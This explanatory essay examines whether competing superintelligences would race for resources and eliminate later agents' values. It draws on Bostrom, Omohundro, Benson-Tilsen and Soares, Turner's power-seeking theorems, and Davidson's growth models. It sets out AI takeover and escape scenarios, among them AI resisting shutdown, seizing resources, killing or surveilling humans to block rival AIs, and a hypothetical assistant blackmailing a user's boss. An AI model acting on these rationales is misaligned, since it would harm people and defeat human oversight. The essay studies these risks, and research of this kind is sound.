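# Competition between early superintelligences: races for resources and the loss of later agents' values

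## What is the worry, and what has to be true for it to hold?

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. Most writing on the dangers of superintelligence is about what a single one would do to humanity. A smaller body of work is about what would happen if several emerged with different aims, or if one emerged well before the rest. They might compete for the same matter, energy and territory, and according to one argument, this competition would leave some agents' aims with no influence on the future.

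Suppose that two superintelligences appear within a few years of each other. One has the goal of turning matter into paperclips. The other has the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as it can, which requires turning matter into computers. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses both goals as examples of how remote an artificial mind's concerns could be from human ones. The two agents would compete even without any ill will, because metal made into paperclips cannot be used for computers. Suppose also that a laboratory hopes to build a third AI in twenty years' time, with the goal of settling other planets with people who live good lives. By then the first two may have split the solar system between them, or one may have beaten the other and taken everything. Either way, the third AI would have no resources to work with, and the laboratory might no longer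 be there to build it.

### The terms

An agent's final goals, or values, are the things it wants for their own sake. The paperclip maker has one final goal, making paperclips. It also has instrumental goals, such as energy, computing power and safety from attack, which it wants only because they help it make paperclips.

A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number showing how much the agent prefers it. For the paperclip maker, the number could simply be a count of paperclips. Some sets of preferences don't fit any such rule. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. No three numbers can rank the cities that way, and the traveller drives in circles, using up time and energy while each loop leaves him no better off by his own preferences.

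An early agent is one that gains great power first, and a later agent is one that comes into existence or gains power after it. Later agents include future people and AIs not yet built.

Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. According to *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a dictatorship could be a singleton, as could a moral code if enough people followed it and had reason to enforce it on the rest. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, but many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect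 each other.

Bostrom allows that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If the paperclip maker rules alone, latecomers get nothing, but a singleton that the rivals had set up together could guarantee each latecomer a share.

In a multipolar outcome, several powerful agents shape the future and none controls the others. Whether a contest between AIs ends that way depends largely on whether one gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take complete control. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

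Clean historical examples are hard to find. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014) proposed Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and many local allies contributed much to these conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting years later, thought the allies made the comparison better, because an AI could also rise to power by advising one side in a war between human factions and be in charge when the war ended.

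### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the worry concerns space. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), modelled interstellar settlement as a race in which nobody enforces property rights, the first to arrive takes each site, and the fastest movers come to make up the frontier. Bostrom took up the wider problem between 2004 and 2006. His essay *The Future of Human Evolution* discussed the danger that evolution among future agents might lead to a terrible outcome, and his note on the singleton listed arms races and Hanson's colonisation race among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, but he still thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

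The claim about what AI systems would want dates from 2008, when Omohundro presented *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show tendencies such as acquiring resources unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 and combined it with the idea of a singleton in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which also defined the decisive strategic advantage. The book gave little space to multipolar outcomes. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a post from an online reading group, this probably did not reflect a wider consensus, and Hanson was perhaps the most vocal of those who thought a multipolar outcome more likely.

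### The argument in steps

1. Powerful agents want resources, whatever their final goals may be.
2. The resources within reach are limited.
3. The agents' goals conflict, so that serving one goal uses up what another needs.
4. A head start matters: an agent that gains power first can take more and keep what it takes.
5. No agreement protects the loser.
6. Therefore some agents' values are eliminated.

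Only the fourth premise explains why latecomers would be the likely victims. Without it, two equal rivals could still fight until one of them had lost everything.

Writers on AI risk often take the first premise for granted, but it is open to dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the picture of an agent with one fixed aim. Human values are often inconsistent and shift with the situation, and the paper argues that truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible. It points to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, whose answers can seem to imply quite different values depending on the prompt. If superintelligences turn out like that, the paperclip maker is a poor model of them. The premise would then be weaker, but an agent with shifting aims would still need energy and computers to pursue them.

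Physics ultimately limits resources. Bostrom expects that a lone superintelligence could keep expanding until the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of its reach. That limit is so distant that some people doubt it would matter. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, records one speaker's view that superintelligence would speed up material progress so much that several value systems could all be satisfied. This reply works for goals that a finite amount of resources can satisfy. It fails for a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, because half a galaxy is always worse for that goal than a whole one. The dispute over scarcity is therefore about which kinds of goals superintelligences would have.

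The third premise rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis makes conflict possible but not certain. Bostrom also describes a possible future in which the third premise is false because all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures have come to accept fundamentally the same values, an outcome he would count as a singleton. A contest over resources could still break out before then if values converged slowly while the agents expanded quickly.

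Bostrom wrote that if competing agents have already secured the accessible resources of space, "a late-starting agent may have no colonization opportunities". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that an industrial boom which makes new resources valuable could reward whoever is most willing to grab them first, so scruples may matter as well as speed. The main doubt is how large a lead any one project could build. In a comment on KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in its productivity. He agreed that a very fast and surprising jump in ability could be decisive, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

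The fifth premise looks the weakest, because it requires that no deal could hold even between parties far better than humans at making deals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a method that human diplomats lack, in which AI delegates could negotiate with full knowledge of each side's secrets, output the agreed terms, and forget the rest. Protection might also come without any agreement. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence too strong for any government to punish. If it deals with humans only once, it steals from them. If they can afterwards move their productive capacity to a rival that steals less, the first superintelligence loses later income by stealing too much, and may do better by taking less. This protects only those who have something the strong want and can take it elsewhere, and the unbuilt third AI has nothing to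 offer.

Other work gives the premise some support. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mainly analyzes one human facing one AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human-level abilities), but it conjectures that with several players, peace probably requires every advanced agent to find confrontation unprofitable. It adds that if there were two misaligned AGIs (systems whose goals their makers did not intend), one might move against humans early just to get ahead of the other. Even when agents do cooperate, the terms may be poor for someone. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes cooperation as a stable pattern that emerges when several intelligences have to live with each other, and warns that many such patterns are usually possible, some far worse than others in welfare and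 in how they share the gains.

The steps therefore stand or fall on different questions.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Powerful agents want resources | Why would agents with different goals want the same resources? What do experiments with present AI systems show? |
| 2. Resources are limited | Why would agents with different goals want the same resources? Would a race across space destroy what is raced for? |
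| 3. Goals conflict | Would rivals fight, divide the resources or merge their goals? |
| 4. A head start matters | Would the first superintelligence shut out all later ones? Should a single developer try to be first? |
| 5. No agreement protects the loser | Would rivals fight, divide the resources or merge their goals? Would several rivals leave room for weaker agents' values? What could be agreed before the race is decided? |
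| 6. Some values are eliminated | Could competition wear away the values of the competitors themselves? |

### What "elimination" can mean

An agent's values are eliminated when they no longer influence what happens. This can occur in four ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

The agent may be destroyed, but this is less final for software, because a program can leave copies. Bostrom suggests that for such agents the continuity of the goal matters more than the survival of any particular machine or program. If the pi calculator loses all its hardware but has left behind a successor that goes on calculating, its values survive. An agent could also wipe out both its rivals and itself in a war. Everyone's values would then be lost, even though that agent never had a decisive strategic advantage.

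Or it may never be created, as happens to the third AI. A leader can cause this without attacking, either by using its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, as Bostrom notes of any agency with a decisive lead, or by leaving no spare matter. Speaking of the values of something that never exists is a little odd, so it may be better to say that the loss falls on the people who would have built it and on the lives it would have made possible. The fifth premise is also most plausible in this case, because an agent that does not exist cannot bargain and can have a share only if someone already present reserves one for it.

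A defeated agent might instead survive without influence, running on a sealed computer and unable to bring about anything it wants. In milder cases, it keeps a little influence. If the winner lets the pi calculator keep one asteroid's worth of processors, for example, it can still use them to pursue its values. Two people can agree on what would happen to the loser and still disagree on whether to call it elimination, because the loser keeps an asteroid but loses the rest of the galaxy.

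Finally, an agent may change its own values to stay competitive. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to generally resist this, since a future self with different goals would not serve the present ones. But both allow exceptions, some of which arise from dealing with rivals. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it. In a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and shows this to others to deter attack. A single change of this sort serves the original goal, but a long series of them might not. The paperclip maker could put more and more of its metal into weapons and probes, then rewrite itself to care about weapons and probes because rivals that already do are gaining on it. It could end up controlling many star systems and making no paperclips.

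That last kind of loss depends on continued rivalry, so a decisive strategic advantage would end it, because the winner would have no rivals left to keep up with. But the same advantage would let the winner prevent the third AI from ever existing.

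## Why would agents with different goals want the same resources?

The paperclip maker and the pi calculator have different goals, but metal and electricity would help with either. Writers on AI call this overlap instrumental convergence. Bostrom defines it as the thesis that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists resources, survival, greater intelligence and better technology among these aims.

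Omohundro had reached a similar conclusion. He considers any system, however it is built, that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Once powerful enough, the system can alter its own software, and each improvement helps with everything it does later, so it will look for faults in itself. Inconsistent preferences are one such fault, as the losses of the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago showed. According to a theorem of economics, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, and Omohundro expects self-improving systems to move towards that pattern. He then argues that the system will want more space, time, matter and usable energy because they help with almost every goal, and that most goals give it no reason to care whether others go without.

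Omohundro's standard example, developed further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013), is a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because resources it takes early serve it for longer, and whoever takes them first can keep others from using them. Most resources are in space, so Omohundro expects such systems to try to be first into any new region. He expects them to try to get what others already hold by trade, manipulation, theft or murder.

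*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it was built to search, and that extra computing power would never lead it to rob a bank. This is right about a program that only compares moves, but Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that, like his robot, can model the world beyond the board and act in it.

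### Regions that an agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides a universe into regions, and at each step an agent decides how to share its stock of resources among them. What the agent can do in a region depends on what it has sent there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource, so the agent may need to acquire a spacecraft before it can do anything in a distant region. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total.

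The agent is indifferent to a region if all the region's possible states are equally valuable to it. The main theorem shows that every optimal plan still extracts something from such a region if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be able to draw new resources from the region without a lasting loss of old ones, much as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. Second, the new resources must allow the agent to achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could.

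An agent that cares mildly about the region will still take its resources if they are useful enough elsewhere. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, *v* what it can achieve elsewhere with them, and *d* the largest difference that the region's own state could make to its utility. If *v* is greater than *u* + *d*, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. Suppose the agent can reach 50 elsewhere on its own and 80 with the region's metal. If ruining the region would lower its utility by at most 10, it takes the metal, because 80 is more than 50 + 10. If ruining the region could lower its utility by 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the region may be safe.

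Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show when an agent would take nearly everything in a region rather than just some of it. Each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it for good and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a digit. It wants as many ones as possible, and some regions count for more than others. If a region counts for nothing and there are enough zeros elsewhere to flip, the agent burns all of the region's digits or all but one. If the region does count, the agent burns its digits or turns them into ones, leaving at most one zero. In both cases, any inhabitants who liked the region's original pattern lose it.

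In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region spares it only if taking its resources would use up more resources than it gained. Abundant resources elsewhere in space are therefore no reason for a superintelligence to leave Earth alone, contrary to a common reassurance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that Earth would be spared, since a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and living matter holds about ten times that amount. Their agent would trade with the inhabitants only while trade brought in more than force would.

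However, the model has only one agent. A rival can appear only as part of a region whose responses the agent can already predict. The agent also always finds the best strategy. The theorems therefore imply that a superintelligence would have a motive to take what another one holds, but they do not show whether it could succeed, or what it would do once it realised that the other had the same motive.

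### Goals that differ without conflicting

Two agents can compete for the same resources even if their final goals are unrelated. Suppose one agent in the Bit Universe values only the eastern regions and another values only the western ones. Each would burn the digits in the other's half for energy. How serious such a conflict becomes depends on how many resources each agent can use.

Suppose two agents want the same 100 units of a resource. If each agent's utility rises in proportion to its holdings, 60 units are twice as good as 30, and the two utilities always add up to 100. One agent can gain only what the other loses, so they are in pure conflict over the division. Both might still prefer a peaceful division to a war that destroyed half the resource.

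Now suppose that each agent needs only 10 units to be completely satisfied. Twenty of the 100 units are enough for both, which leaves 80. Neither agent has a reason to take anything from the other, however different their goals are.

If one agent's utility is proportional to the resources it holds and the other needs only 10 units, the first would like all 100. But leaving 10 units for the other agent would satisfy it fully and lower the first agent's utility by only a tenth of the maximum. The number of agents also matters. Ten agents that need 10 units each use all 100, so if they keep what they have, an eleventh that arrives later gets nothing, even though each agent wants little.

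Many goals would fall in between. If an agent's utility grows with the square root of its holdings, 50 units are worth about 71 per cent as much to it as 100. The agent always wants more, but each further unit matters less, so it would be warier of risking its share in a war.

### Why a satisfied agent may still want more

The peaceful case depends on the 10 units being secure once acquired. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them, even a tiny gain is worth having. An agent that cared about a single planet could likewise use material from the rest of the cosmos to build defences around it.

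An impatient agent might still keep expanding. If it discounts the future at a steady rate, distant benefits count for very little today, but Bostrom points out that distant costs shrink by the same factor. A probe worth launching now would therefore still be worth launching in 100 million years.

The example with 100 units changes if the agents also want safety. Suppose an agent with 10 units and no defences has a 90 per cent chance of keeping them. Spending ten more units on defence raises the chance to 99 per cent, and another ten raises it to 99.9 per cent. The agent now has a use for the spare 80 units, and so does its neighbour. Each also has to worry about the other getting them, since a neighbour with 90 units could overrun an agent with 10.

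But this desire is fairly weak. Going from 20 to 30 units raised the agent's chance of keeping its original 10 by less than one percentage point. If taking those last ten units carried a 2 per cent risk of a war in which it would lose everything, that chance would fall from 99 to about 98 per cent, so the agent would do better to stop at 20. An agent whose utility is proportional to its resources would accept the same gamble, because it would end up with 29.4 units on average (98 per cent of 30), well above the 20 it already has. Easily satisfied agents may therefore compete for safety, but a modest risk is enough to deter them.

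Bostrom's reasoning about unlimited expansion mainly concerns a superintelligence without serious rivals, which can gather resources while giving up almost nothing. He acknowledges that uncertainty about other superintelligences raises strategic considerations that nobody fully understands and that may qualify the thesis in important ways.

### How many goals favour power?

These examples all use goals chosen to make a point. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what holds for most goals. Their agent moves around a finite set of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They measure a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward rules.

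"Most" here means most of the possible ways to shuffle one reward rule's rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can shut down permanently, or stay on and settle in room A or room B, and the rewards for these three endings are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. One of the rooms has the highest reward in four of the six possible orders, so a patient agent stays on in those four and shuts down in the other two. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one case in 1,001.

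Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. If the options that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the first choice as the second. They apply the idea to the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to a single final screen while survival keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward rules favour staying alive, including rules unrelated to the game's usual score.

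None of this proves that agents will take resources from one another. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Their theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can observe completely. Optimal behaviour is a demanding assumption, and a chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to behaviour that systems learn in training.

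Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states this way. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours entering it, and designers could apparently make AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between these states and shutdown, then the number of states behind each choice is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument that agents resist shutdown depended on that number. A real agent also acts on the rewards it has, so we can learn from shuffled rewards only if we know that training could easily have produced them. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, acknowledging that designers try to choose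 good rewards rather than assign them at random.

Thorstad's broader objection to instrumental convergence is that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would accept the ruin of everyone else to get it. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering others might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

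Dreamland does not undermine the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which do not depend on counting goals. The bank robbery is more relevant, and it fits their model if the scruples Thorstad describes are treated as a large *d*. The disagreement is about how much a superintelligence would care about what it destroyed. Thorstad is optimistic, partly because language models already understand morality quite well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a powerful agent would behave, because the question made the right answer obvious and the model gave up nothing by choosing it. An AI that cared deeply about human welfare might also not extend that concern to rival machines,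 and could have a strong reason to keep metal away from a paperclip maker.

### Agents without a single goal

The formal results all give the agent a definite utility function or reward rule. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen objects that an agent with one fixed aim would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, too many for any computer to examine. Planning in the real world is harder still, because nobody can list all the possible moves. An agent that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then for the side effects of each plan.

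Heylighen argues that living things avoid this problem because their many partial preferences direct their attention to what is relevant. Language models avoid it by choosing continuations that are plausible given human writing, which makes human flesh an unlikely choice of raw material for paperclips. He also thinks that these systems have no drive of their own to acquire resources. Animals inherited that drive from ancestors that competed to survive, but developers and users select AI for its usefulness, and its goals come from whoever writes the prompt.

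Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10^88 sequences of moves, so that figure proves less than it seems to. Similarly, a superintelligence would only need a better plan for acquiring resources than its rivals had, not the best possible one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the related point that you can predict that a chess program that plays far better than you will win, even though you cannot predict its next move.

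An AI can also take harmful intermediate steps toward a goal that someone else gave it. Heylighen describes a hypothetical AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss with. He expects guardrails to prevent such obvious wrongs. But the AI in his example has still formed an instrumental goal to serve its user's goal, and an AI ordered to make paperclips could seek metal in the same way.

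Another reply is that training may make future systems more goal-directed than chatbots. A system that works on a project for several weeks must keep pursuing its aim through many setbacks, while one that answers single questions has little use for a lasting aim. Developers who reward finished projects may strengthen that persistence, along with any habit of gathering computing time or access that helps to finish them. Such habits can continue when they no longer help. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. He thinks that capable models with broad training are much less likely to make this kind of mistake. A system might also take on a new aim for each long project and keep none of them afterwards. Two copies of the same model could then compete for processors during one project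 and work together on the next.

Competition would also push agents towards consistency. Bostrom notes that correcting inconsistent beliefs takes effort, and that an agent may lose little by keeping them if nobody is around to exploit them. Among competing superintelligences, there probably would be a rival around to exploit inconsistency, which could, for example, keep selling tickets to the circling traveller. Omohundro compares this to markets and natural selection, in which competitors profit from each other's irrational behaviour.

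Researchers can test whether a system's preferences are consistent by offering it the same choices in many wordings and checking whether its answers fit a single ranking. Even if the answers fit perfectly, researchers would not know how hard the system would compete for resources, because an agent that wants exactly 10 of 100 available units of a resource can be as consistent as one that wants all 100.

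## Would the first superintelligence shut out all later ones?

An agent that has secured everything it wants could still lose it to an agent that nobody has built yet. Suppose the paperclip maker is the first superintelligence, and the laboratory from the earlier example is twenty years away from finishing its AI for settling other planets. A year after its release, that AI might be able to defend itself, threaten revenge and offer a deal. It can do none of these while it is only a plan, so the paperclip maker could face less difficulty if it acted early.

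### Why stop a rival that does not exist?

Nate Soares, who co-created the Bit Universe, applies this reasoning to humans in *But why would the AI kill us?* People who have just built one superintelligence can probably build another, and the second could rival the first even if the people themselves can't. Soares thinks the first superintelligence would find it easier to take the humans apart for materials than to protect everything it owns from whatever they build next. It could let them live under surveillance, but it would then have to catch every secret attempt to build another, made by people trying to outwit it.

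Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote a book on the danger. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. If that is right, nobody could make the first superintelligence leave room for a second.

In a reply to Soares's post, Paul Christiano disputed that an AI would need to kill humans. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humans. Another commenter pointed out that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' own bodies. An AI that cared about people even slightly could therefore let them live.

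This disagreement matters a great deal to the humans but hardly at all to the third AI. Guards who keep people alive and harmless would also stop them from building a rival, so the third AI never comes into existence in either case. This seems more likely the fewer resources the guarding takes.

Some goals would give the first superintelligence a reason not to shut out all later ones. If it wanted the universe to contain as many different minds as possible, it would want to create new ones, though it might make sure they were all too weak to threaten it. An easily satisfied agent might tolerate a small risk from newcomers if closing every laboratory meant risking a war. Even a superintelligence that wanted to shut out all others from its first day might be unable to do so for years. Until it controlled some territory, it would have to act against laboratories that governments and armies protect,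 and an open attempt could start a fight that it would lose.

Christiano and Soares also disagree about how long that period would last. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AI systems, each of which has to grow fast or seize resources to win. Soares does not expect drawn-out fights of that kind. He suspects this is because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano thinks it could.

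### Attack, defence and delay

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this question in their draft *The Polarity Problem*. The first AGI starts to prepare an attack as soon as it is free to act and capable of planning one. The second AGI reaches the same point after some delay, and then needs time to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < delay + defence time.

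Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the delay is 15 days and the defence takes 3. The second AGI is safe on day 18, twelve days before the attack, so both survive. If the delay is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the first AGI strikes 54 days before the second can begin its defence.

Nobody knows these durations, so the model also accepts probabilities. Someone who expects the delay to last months and both attack and defence to take days might put the chance of a single survivor at 92 per cent or more. With averages like those in the 30-day example and a few days' uncertainty about each, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use these figures to illustrate how much the result depends on the inputs, though they lean towards fast attacks. They cite research on computer security which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If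 attacker and defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, the flaws are probably different, in which case the attack works. With enough investment, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws and may gain the advantage.

The third AI does very badly in this model. Its delay is twenty years, so it would survive only if the attack took longer than that or someone else defended it before it was built.

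An AGI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. The number of rivals also matters, because sole control requires beating all of them. A leader with a 90 per cent chance against each of five independent rivals has only a 59 per cent chance of beating all five, just below the 60 per cent it needs. Its real chance would probably be lower, since it would have to divide its resources among five attacks.

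Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AGI may not know whether it is the leader. If a more advanced system might be running in another laboratory, attacking looks less likely to succeed and defending looks more valuable. They conclude that several AGIs are more likely to survive if each is unsure of its position. Bargaining, which their model excludes, could make that outcome even more likely.

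The model also assumes that every AGI has the same attack time and the same defence time, whatever its abilities, so the speed at which AI improves does not affect who wins. Bostrom had argued that it does. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then has a strong superintelligence three months before its nearest competitor reaches the nine-month point. Bostrom's view seems more plausible, because a strong superintelligence would presumably need much less time to plan an attack than its weaker competitor would to plan a defence.

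### From a lead in time to a lead in power

The advantage from a six-month lead depends on how fast the leader is growing. If two agents start with the same output and each doubles it in every period *T*, an agent with a lead of *L* will have 2^(*L*/*T*) times the other's output, because it has doubled *L*/*T* more times.

| Lead | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every three months | Output doubles every month |
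|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1.4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 4,096 to 1 |

In recent decades, national economies have doubled roughly every 30 years. At that pace, a country would need a fifteen-year lead to get the 1.4 to 1 advantage in output that a six-month lead gives when output doubles yearly. A leader with that advantage could still lose to two followers who joined forces. With a 64 to 1 advantage, it could outproduce sixty followers combined.

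A follower can make up for a late start by starting larger. If factories double every month, a follower that starts six months late would be level with the leader if it began with 64 times as many factories as the leader did. While both grow exponentially at the same rate, a leader that is ahead gets further ahead in absolute terms, but its share of the total does not change.

Faster-than-exponential growth would change the share. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson explains why growth might speed up. An economy today can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and those workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more workers. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth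 significantly.

His illustration uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the current size, so a larger economy grows faster. Take *k* = 0.01 per year, and let one economy start at size 2 and the other at size 1. The first initially grows at 2 per cent a year and the second at 1 per cent. After 25 years their sizes are 4 and 1.33, a ratio of 3 to 1. After 40 years the ratio is 6 to 1, and after 49 years it is 51 to 1. In the fiftieth year the equation makes the larger economy infinite, which cannot happen, so the comparison holds only until the leader approaches the limits of technology.

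A head start widens the gap in size in the same way. If two equal agents follow this curve six months apart, the leader is twice the follower's size when the leader has six months left before the equation breaks down, and seven times its size with one month left. Much of the final gap therefore opens in the last few months, when the follower has the least time to react.

### Could the followers keep up?

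Davidson uses this reasoning to ask whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, simply by outgrowing the rest. Trade is the first obstacle, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. A country with 25 per cent of world output, roughly the United States' share, would lose to the other 75 per cent if they traded with each other, so the leader first needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an AI lead could provide it, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

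The second obstacle is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to build them. But if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. With output doubling every year or faster, the loss would not last long. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

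Davidson is more convinced by a third objection, that followers can copy the leader's technology. Inventing something is usually harder than reproducing it, and countries such as Japan and China grew quickly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. Superintelligent AI would also be most profitable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the leading country. American companies might sell AI advice to German manufacturers, who would then build the first advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next ones there. A government that wanted to keep the technology at home would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

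Users of the forum LessWrong debated the essay under the title *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. One commenter had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed it up. He objected that if the leader progresses at 100 times the normal rate, humans elsewhere will still need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it will be obsolete. He added that spying would get harder because no human in the leading country would need to know the important secrets. He compared a six-month lead at that pace to a fifty-year lead in military technology.

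Davidson replied that superintelligent AI would speed up copying as well as invention. The commenter agreed that it would if both sides had similar AI, but he was imagining followers with worse AI. Davidson accepted that in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a follower six months behind might copy too slowly, but said that the rapid improvement of AI software would eventually level off. If the leader still needed many years after that to build factories and robots, the followers would have time to obtain AI of about the same quality. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether rapid industrial growth would begin during the period of rapid AI progress or well after it.

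Whether a single company, perhaps with its AI in charge, could outgrow everyone else depends on the same question of timing. Forethought's essay supposes that a company has a trillion dollars' worth of factories and robots, and nine months before a competitor matches its AI. The rest of the world owns about 400 trillion dollars' worth. If the company's machines can double their number every month, it ends with 512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If they double once a year, it ends with about 1.7 trillion. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably not overtake everyone else. He later added that AI would be much better than AGI by the time its software stopped improving rapidly, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

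A single superintelligence resembles the company more than the country. Davidson notes that competition between American firms would spread technology abroad even if the government wanted to keep it at home, and that a company could more easily refuse trades that would spread its technology. The paperclip maker could refuse them more easily still, because its copies all want paperclips and have no careers or shareholders to consider.

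The followers might also combine against the leader. Players of strategy games often do this when one empire gets ahead. If five followers each face a leader four times their size, together they are stronger than it is. If the leader were 64 times the size of each follower, the same alliance would be far too weak. The followers would therefore have to recognise the danger while the ratio was still small, and trust each other enough to act.

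Davidson considers a related reason for restraint. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who feared this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could remove that fear, and a group of AIs with identical goals would have little reason for it.

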